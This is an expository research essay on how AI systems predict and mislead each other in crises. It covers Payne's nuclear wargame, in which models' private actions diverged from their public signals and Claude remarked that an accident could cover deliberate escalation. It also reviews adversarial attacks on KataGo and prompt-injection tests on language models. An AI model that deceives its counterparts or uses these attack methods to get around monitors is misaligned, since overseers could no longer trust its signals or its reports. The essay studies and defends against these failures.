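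How reliable such an alarm is depends on how common lies are. If one statement in three is a lie, about 98 percent of the alarms are right. If only one in a thousand is, the detector flags about ten honest statements for every lie it catches. The 1 percent false-alarm rate came from ordinary conversation, and it might be higher in tense negotiations, where an honest party also has to think about deception.

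A full understanding of a model's workings would give firmer answers, but Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for narrower problems where it could measure progress. The team measures progress on test tasks that stand in for the real problem, and a lie detector that did well on them might still fail in a real negotiation.

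Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could read Llama's internals because its weights are public. An inspector would need access to a rival's private system and, as with readable code, would have to know that the system inspected was the one that would act. Lohn suggests that a defender who captured an attacking AI agent might be able to read its intentions, which is impossible with ordinary malware. But if the attacker can update the agent at any time, the intentions of the people who control it are as hard to discern as before.

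A government could also withhold information from its AI negotiator. If the negotiator hasn't been told about a secret mobilisation, it can deny one without lying, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag the denial.

### Who has to be nearly perfect

One difference between these contests is which side can make mistakes and still succeed. Someone hiding preparations for an invasion fails if a few good traces get out, so more thorough searching should favour the finder. The army that China hid in 1950 from airmen searching by eye would be much harder to hide from satellites whose pictures an AI checks every day. But when a country plans to disarm a nuclear power, the hider can succeed even if most of its weapons are found, because the plan fails if a few survive.

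How long a lead in finding out lasts also depends on how quickly the other side can respond. Quieter submarines take years to build, so a side that learns to detect the current ones can keep its lead for years. A software developer can fix a flaw the same day it learns of it, so a lead in finding flaws lasts only while the flaws stay secret. In that kind of contest, both sides may become very good at finding out yet know less about each other than before, because each hides what it has found.

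Cooperation from the hider improves the odds of finding out more than any sensor does. If the owners of two AI systems both want to avoid a war, they could agree to a joint inspection of the systems, and progress in reading the systems' internals would then directly help the inspectors. Owners who expect to gain from surprise will refuse. The other side can learn something from a refusal, but weak parties may refuse as well as strong ones, as in Lindsey's model.

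Resolve is probably the hardest thing to find out, because if a cabinet has not yet decided whether to fight, there is no decision for a spy to uncover.

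## Experiments on how well AI models predict their opponents

Historians have to work out from letters, minutes and memoirs what one leader expected of another. This is easier with AI models, because an experimenter can make a model write down a forecast before every move and then compare it with what the opponent did.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted their opponents in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won.

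On each turn, a player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both players moved at the same time. Under the detailed rules, a player saw the opponent's signal and action together on the following turn, so the signal gave no advance notice of that turn's action. A memory panel listed the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns and showed serious deceptions for longer.

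The players chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne scored each action between −95 and 1000 points and measured forecast errors in these points. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead ended the game at once, so a player could lose because of one bad forecast.

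### How far off the forecasts were

| Forecaster | Number of forecasts | Average error | Average bias (positive means too low) | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more | Average miss when too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 179 |

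Payne's main text introduces the average errors while discussing the games without deadlines, but according to the appendix they cover all 21 games. The table supports the appendix, since its counts add up to about 650, and two players each making one forecast on 329 turns would produce 658. The figures in the last column are larger than the average errors because they cover only the turns on which a model guessed too low.

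Claude's bias was close to zero because its high and low guesses nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents more consistently, but Claude was further off when it guessed too low.

Claude's average error of 85 points is hard to judge. Recalling an ambassador counts as 10 points and a full-scale conventional assault as 80, so a forecaster that confused the two would be off by 70 points, less than Claude's average. Near the top of the ladder, a one-step mistake can add 150 points to the error, so the averages depend heavily on the nuclear turns. Payne's accuracy table also includes no simple baseline, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last action, so we can't tell how much of the models' accuracy came from understanding the opponent.

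The models also faced different tasks. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts come from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond signalling that it might use nuclear weapons (125 points). These were probably some of the easiest forecasts in the tournament.

Payne treats the models' written descriptions of each other as further evidence of insight, but some of their content came from the briefings the models were given. GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leader as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. GPT-5.2's briefing had already described the opposing leader in almost the same words.

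### Restraint until the deadline

Claude was the most accurate forecaster and won the most games, 8 of its 12 against other models, but it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six games out of eight. Payne describes four turns on which its opponents failed to see an escalation coming:

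| Scenario | Forecaster | Turn | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for minerals | Claude | 15 of 15 | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) | 370 |
| Standoff | Claude | 11 of 12 | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) | 600 |
| Regime survival | Gemini | 19 of 20 | Maximum conventional effort (100) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | 625 |
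| Fear of a first strike | Gemini | 5 of 15 | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | 600 |

For 18 turns of the regime survival game, GPT-5.2 made threats that went further than its actions. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold, partly because Gemini's larger arsenal would deter it.

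In two of the four cases, the forecaster had named the danger. During the standoff, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on earlier nuclear signals but that "desperation may override those constraints". In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might hide the move to a real strategic strike. Both then forecast something much milder. (The first-strike game ended ten turns before its deadline, so time pressure explains it less well. Its briefing told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive.)

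Payne concludes that the models could identify a risk without factoring it into their forecasts. That may be right, but it is hard to tell because each player had to name one action, with high, medium or low confidence. If Gemini assigned a 30 percent chance to a nuclear strike and a 70 percent chance to a conventional offensive, it was right both to mention the strike and to forecast the offensive. One would need its probabilities on many such turns to judge whether it gave the danger enough weight.

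The mineral race looks more like a plain reasoning error. The briefing told both sides that whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude had the same briefing, but it extrapolated from five turns in which GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signalled. If Claude had considered what it would do in GPT-5.2's position, with one turn left and nothing to lose, it might have predicted the strike. More capable models should make this mistake less often.

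Even a better forecaster would have found this difficult for other reasons. Each game has only one final turn, so the memory panel could not show how this opponent behaved when time ran out. Payne also leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had been restrained in order to deceive. If it decided only at the end, there was no earlier plan to detect.

The models' failure to learn from Claude's signals is stronger evidence of poor reasoning, because that pattern repeated. At levels below 200 points, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70 percent of the time it went further than it had signalled. Its opponents had this record in their memory panels but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.2 took the overshooting as a sign that Claude could not judge or control its own escalation.

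### Accidents that look deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level (125 points or more), the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the player's own estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. That player learned of the change, but the opponent saw only the resulting action.

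Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and changed 46 actions, about 7 percent of the tournament's total. Someone who read every player's intentions perfectly would still have mispredicted those actions. Some of the changes were very large. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, in the last two games in the table above, it had chosen a lower level and an accident escalated it. In the regime survival game, the accident increased Gemini's prediction error from 625 points to 900.

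The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Whether it was an error depends on the opponent. Suppose accidents affect 10 percent of nuclear-level actions. If an opponent deliberately goes further than it signaled 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of the overshoots its rival sees are pure accidents. If it does so 65 percent of the time, roughly Claude's rate at those levels, only about one in twenty is. Assuming intent was therefore usually correct against Claude, but it would usually have been wrong against an opponent that rarely went further than it signaled on purpose.

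An honest player therefore had a good reason to explain its accidents. No model did, even though the prompts told them to consider it. Payne suggests that they may have preferred to keep their opponents uncertain, and Claude wrote in one game that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation. An explanation would also have been hard to believe, since a deceiver could have offered the same one. The players had no way to prove that an escalation was accidental, such as an accident log that both sides could read.

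### What 21 games can show

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to be statistically confident of every finding. Claude and GPT-5.2 met in only three deadline games. The deadline games also used their own scenarios, some of which warned of annihilation or a coup, so it is hard to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The stakes were invented, and nobody knows whether a model would be easier or harder to predict if it believed the crisis was real.

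Newer models have since replaced all three. The three also came from different companies, so comparing them does not show whether more capable models predict opponents better. Testing that would require comparing several generations of models in the same game.

### When the same question gets different answers

A forecast can also fail because the opponent's behaviour is partly random. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They tested eight AI models on many variations of 151 nuclear policy scenarios, and gave each model every prompt five times, reordering the answer options each time. In half of the scenarios, the models chose how far a state should escalate, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use.

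A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent at 72 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least at 25 percent. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On 11 percent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well anyone could forecast a single answer. At least four of the five runs agreed on 67 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least three agreed on about 85 percent. An observer who knew in hindsight each model's most common answer to each prompt, and always forecast it, would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The real limit is probably a little lower, because with only five runs the most common answer is partly a matter of luck. Even a perfectly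 calibrated forecast of this kind would sometimes be wrong, so acting on it would still be a gamble, as it is for the drivers in Chicken.

The owner of a model can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which makes them choose their words partly at random. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should usually produce the same answer. But *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) found that this does not make a model's decisions stable. The study asked five models, all now outdated, for open-ended advice in a crisis between the United States and China. With the randomness on, 20 answers to one prompt tended to differ in meaning as well as wording.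 For most of the models, rewording the prompt at a temperature of 0 without changing its meaning could alter the advice even more than rerunning the same prompt with the randomness on.

Turning off the randomness would therefore help an observer who could see the counterpart's exact prompt. A rival government would keep its prompt secret, so the observer would still be uncertain, but because of hidden information rather than randomness. A model's owner could also run it many times and follow the most common answer, though the owner might not want to if being predictable would help its opponent.

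*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. Each model faced each version of the decision 30 times. In a version where the nuclear power was already sure to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended one in 53 percent of English runs, so predicting any single run would be little better than guessing. Telling Claude to reason in English raised its rate from 40 to 93 percent, even though the prompt was already in English.

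Some shifts like these are regular enough for an observer to learn. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found that, in a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models it tested escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. An observer who knows the general direction still does not know what one model will do on a particular occasion.

Even a consistent model can be hard to predict from its behavior in other settings. Touchent's experiment presented the decision as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory, and GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run. In Payne's games, the same model never chose all-out nuclear war, and in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. These situations were very different, but a rival that had studied GPT-5.2 in only one of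 them could have been confidently wrong about it in another.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting tournaments give better evidence on whether accuracy improves with capability, because they have tested successive models on similar questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, still beat the best language model on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The typical member of the public had already fallen from second place on the benchmark to 22nd within about a year, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

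By July 2026 the superforecasters had lost their clear lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. The Cassi system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its success is due to these methods as well as to better models.

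Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

The objection does not apply to tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions during the same season. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of top bots against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

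| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots did worse in early 2025 before nearly catching up with the professionals. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, whose system came third in a spring 2026 tournament that included people.

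This progress should help most in disputes that turn on public evidence, where better forecasts would narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates.

### Predicting people, and rivals who react

Tournament questions also cover political decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as an example. But the forecaster is an outsider that does not have to act on its answer, and the American government has no reason to change its plans to make the forecast wrong.

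*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared the decisions of six models with those of student groups in four political crisis simulations. The students played first and chose among three to six options for each decision. The models then received the same briefings. In the first round, each model matched the students on between 25 and 54 percent of decisions. In the second round, each matched them on between 16 and 33 percent, about what random guessing would achieve.

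These results show how well a model would predict people if it assumed they would choose as it does. By the second round, that method was nearly useless. A model asked to forecast the students' choices, which none of these were, might have done much better. The fall in agreement between rounds is also partly an artefact, because the simulation with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round. It is also unclear how often people would have matched each other, because no second group of students played the same roles.

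None of these results measures how well a model predicts an opponent who responds to the prediction. Suppose Gemini had expected GPT-5.2's strike on turn 19 of the regime survival game. Its best reply might have been to escalate on turn 18, and if GPT-5.2 had foreseen that, it would have had a reason to strike on turn 17. Each side's better forecast would have changed what the other was trying to forecast. The theorems about opponents of equal ability suggest that improvements on both sides can partly cancel out in this way, but Payne didn't design the tournament to test that.

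A direct test would run several generations of one company's models through the same crisis, first upgrading only one player and then both. Each model would give a probability for each of its opponent's possible actions instead of a single guess. The test would also rerun the opponent many times from the same position to measure how predictable its choice was.

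## Tests of superhuman systems on hostile and unfamiliar inputs

The models in Payne's games could not search each other for weaknesses before playing. A real rival might obtain a copy of the system it faces and look for inputs that make it fail. Forecasting scores measure how often a system is wrong on the inputs it normally receives (average-case error), so they are little help in predicting how badly it would do on the input an enemy would choose (worst-case error).

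Suppose a system checks 1,000 radar tracks a day for missiles and always misclassifies one possible track in a million. In ordinary use, it makes a mistake about once in three years. An enemy with a copy could test 1,000 tracks a second and would find one that the system misclassifies in about 17 minutes on average. If the enemy can then produce that track in the real world, the system will be wrong every time.

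| Share of tracks the system gets wrong | Average time between mistakes in ordinary use | Average time for an enemy to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 years | 17 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 2,700 years | 12 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 million years | 32 years |

The more skilled a system is, the longer an enemy has to search for inputs that make it fail, and enough skill could make a blind search hopeless. But if the enemy can learn from near misses, it can narrow the search.

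### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ran a search of this kind against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could find out what the copy would do in any position but could not see the numbers inside the copy's neural network.

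The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early, but only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After the researchers added one rule to KataGo, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version. It won 96 percent of its games against that version and 97 percent against the original, at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the new attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

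The new attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its training games probably included few such rings. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network evaluates whether a group of stones is safe by checking one small area at a time, which fails when the group forms a ring.

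A Go expert on the team learned the trick from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the best humans need a head start against KataGo. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

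Giving KataGo more time per move helped only somewhat. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

### What the defences achieved

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old type.

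The first two defences worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers, with these results:

| Defence | Positions the program examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly developed attacker | 512 | 81% |
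| Nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other attackers used variations on the ring. To a human player these variations look similar and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next. The attacker in the third and fourth rows needed less than 5 percent of the computing that went into the program it played.

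The fourth row shows that the defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one known attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They think a Go program could become fully robust if someone found a way to discover attacks with much less computing and trained the program on enough of them.

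Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network. This cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 percent, but they measured it on 24 games from the original attack. They did not train a new attacker against their design, the test that the earlier defences failed.

Experiments in other games show a similar gap between average and worst-case performance. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), closely matched card-game programs differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran that test only once per program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that practice against varied opponents made programs harder to exploit, but a trained exploiter still beat each of them more than half the time. In *When Actions Disappear*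 (2026), an attacker could remove some of a poker program's options. Targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a very small version of the game and 4.8 times in a larger one.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that played an exact equilibrium strategy would have no weakness of this kind, just as no opponent can exploit a fair coin toss in matching pennies. Poker programs such as Libratus aim for such a strategy, and Wang and colleagues suggest similar methods for Go. But these methods require a description of the game, and nobody can list every move available in an international crisis.

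### Whether larger language models are harder to fool

A government would be more likely to use a language model than a Go program to read intelligence reports. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of language models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Most tests were simple sorting tasks, such as spotting spam. The attacks added computer-selected text designed to cause a mistake.

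Without special training, larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model over 50 times the size of another in the same family was easier to fool.

Training on examples of attacks helped models of every size resist them. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing. They were also better at resisting hostile text placed somewhat differently than in training, but no model resisted it reliably when it moved to the very beginning of the input.

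The study also compared the computing needed for attack and defense. At every model size, if attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker succeeded more often. But defenders of larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues note that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing than defending it. The defender also needs to train the model only once, while the attacker in these tests had to use more computing for each input.

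Later studies disagree about whether larger models resist bad inputs better. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 models a few worked examples, some with false answers. Models with more capacity generally tolerated more false answers, though one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did slightly better than one with 7 billion. The result is encouraging for systems that have to weigh mixed evidence, but false answers are a cruder attack than text tailored to one model.

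*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measured how often hostile instructions worked when hidden in material that a model has to process. They worked 47 percent of the time on a model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5 percent of the time on a compressed 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. On another company's 8-billion-parameter model, which had similar accuracy on ordinary inputs, they worked only 27 percent of the time. How a company trains its models may therefore matter more than their size.

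Newer models are still vulnerable to hostile text in their inputs. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models working as agents, including GPT-5.4, and found that such attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2 percent, but a spending limit had cut its runs short.

### Systematic and erratic errors

An enemy gains most from mistakes it can reproduce. Suppose two systems judge 100 situations, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The first is always wrong about the same 10 situations. The second has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong each time it judges any situation. Taking the majority verdict of five runs cuts the second system's error rate to about 0.9 percent but leaves the first system's at 10 percent. An enemy that learns which 10 situations fool the first system can try to stage one.

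Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error more capable models make. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. They then split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

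The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The questions themselves may explain some of this, since a long argument can lead to more different answers than a short one. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as erratic or became more so, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias.

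In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also points out that because the measure is a ratio, a high score doesn't show that a model's reasoning is muddled. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, although it rarely makes mistakes. One of the researchers agreed that some of the original wording went too far, and the revised paper says the effect of size depends on the experiment.

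The study used ordinary test questions, not ones chosen to exploit a particular model. If strong models' mistakes on such questions are mostly erratic, running a model several times and combining the answers should remove many of them. An enemy would look for the mistakes that remain, as the attackers in Go did.

### False evidence about a threat

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A and B can settle if both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6. A third party that wants them to fight could plant false evidence that B's army is collapsing. If this raises A's estimate of its chance above 0.8, A will demand more than B is willing to concede, and no deal is possible. The third party doesn't need to be better than A's system at judging wars, just as the attacker in Go didn't need to be good at Go.

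Planting such evidence could be easier than the Go attack in one respect. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, while someone trying to fool a system that judges threats could forge any of the photographs, intercepted messages and news reports it may read. *RIPA* (2026) tested hostile inputs on robots controlled by five language models and found that larger models were not necessarily safer. Two of the smaller models resisted text that openly told them to ignore their instructions, but not text that disguised its purpose. The study included only one model of each size, so it can't show a general trend.

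The forger's job is harder in other respects. Wang's attacker learned the result of every practice game. A government would try to keep its system secret, and a forger might never learn whether a forgery had worked. A forger without a copy could practise on a similar public system, but attacks often work less well against systems other than the one they were developed on. The attacker trained against KataGo won only 6.1 percent of its games against one other strong Go program and 3.5 percent against another.

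### Whether a system can notice that something is wrong

A capable system could avoid disaster by noticing that an input was strange and declining to act on it, even if it did not understand the input. KataGo showed little sign of this ability. In the games it lost to the ring trick, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. Often the estimate did not drop sharply until one move before it lost the ring.

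The network may have contained a usable warning, however. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring, and found that a few parts of the network responded very differently. A monitor might be able to watch those parts. But the researchers knew where to look because they already knew about the ring, so this method would not necessarily reveal a trick they didn't know about.

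Language models also rarely object openly to hostile text. In *INFUSE*, no model refused in more than 1 percent of runs. The models may still have noticed some hostile instructions, since a model can ignore one and carry on with its task, and about four fifths of the attacks failed. But an operator who relied on refusals to flag attacks would have had almost no warning.

Running a system several times would not reveal a mistake it makes every time, and agreement between the runs could make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. A checker that reasons differently would be more useful. For example, an amateur Go player watching KataGo could have pointed out the ring of stones.

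Holding back is also risky when the threat might be real. Suppose a system reads 100,000 reports a day, and a monitor flags one genuine report in 1,000 as strange. On a quiet day, analysts can check the 100 or so flagged reports. In a crisis, many more genuine reports will look strange, because countries seldom mobilise for war. An enemy that knows the system waits for human checks could make its real preparations look strange and attack during the delay.

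## Models of shared origin: mutual predictability and shared errors

An amateur could have warned KataGo about the ring of stones because people learn Go differently than KataGo did. Two AI systems may have learned the same way. If they have a shared lineage, meaning they come from the same data, methods or parent model, each may predict the other's actions well, and both may be wrong about the same things.

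### How AI systems come to resemble each other

The simplest case of shared origin is that both parties use the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that users want one of the few most capable models, so agents that meet will often run on the same one. Companies also build products by further training a model that someone else has released. Developers who start from scratch still use much of the same public text and similar methods. Some train new models on the answers of existing ones, which can also happen by accident because the internet now contains so much AI-written text.

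Outsiders can't always tell when two systems are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a web page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71 to 82 percent, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 10 to 20 percent. The researchers suggest that shared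 data and AI-written training text might explain this similarity, but they did not test either explanation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request look alike on this measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 80 percent, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the resemblance survives the objection. Neither team compared the models with people, who might also repeat each other. (When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, about 80 percent of the answers mentioned a river.)

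### Asking what one would do oneself

An AI system can try to predict a near-copy of itself by considering what it would do in the copy's place. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know what they themselves would do. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second letter, and trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama's predictions were correct 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model.

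Llama's advantage did not extend to predicting whether it would change an answer under pressure, where GPT-4o was slightly better, and the training did not clearly improve coordination with copies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study, which found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves. On that evidence, a model should be able to predict a close relative almost as well as itself.

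Neither may be easy, though. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would show behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer or lying under pressure, and then measured what they did. The table shows how well several methods predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the method was useless.

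| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seemed to have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own habits. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

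Observing related models predicted a system's behaviour better than asking the system did, but the size of the advantage depended on the behaviour. The correlation between a model's behaviour and that of the other models was 0.89 for cheating on tests and −0.09 for one measure of how agents handled policies during long tasks. A crisis negotiation is probably more like the long tasks.

A party could also run its own copy of the rival's system to see what it does, but it would need to know the situation the rival's system was in. When Blandfort and Pawar measured models on invented scenarios that resembled the real tests, the average correlation was only 0.14. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy must have the same base model, instructions and surrounding software. In a dispute, the two systems work for opposite sides, so their instructions will differ even if nothing else does.

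Private information is a further obstacle. In the earlier example, where B may be weak or tough, A already knows how each type would respond to its demand. A would not learn which type it faces by running a copy of B's system, so the risk of war would stay the same.

Thinking alike can also be a problem when the parties need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* notes that some games require copies to take distinct roles, and two identical robots exploring a building might both choose the same room. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) adds that acting alike can cause congestion and duplicated effort. Unrelated models have the opposite problem. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two competent models may fail to make the same choice if different options stand out to them.

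### Cooperation based on similarity

Similar agents might cooperate without being able to read each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied programs that receive only one number measuring how different they are from each other. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

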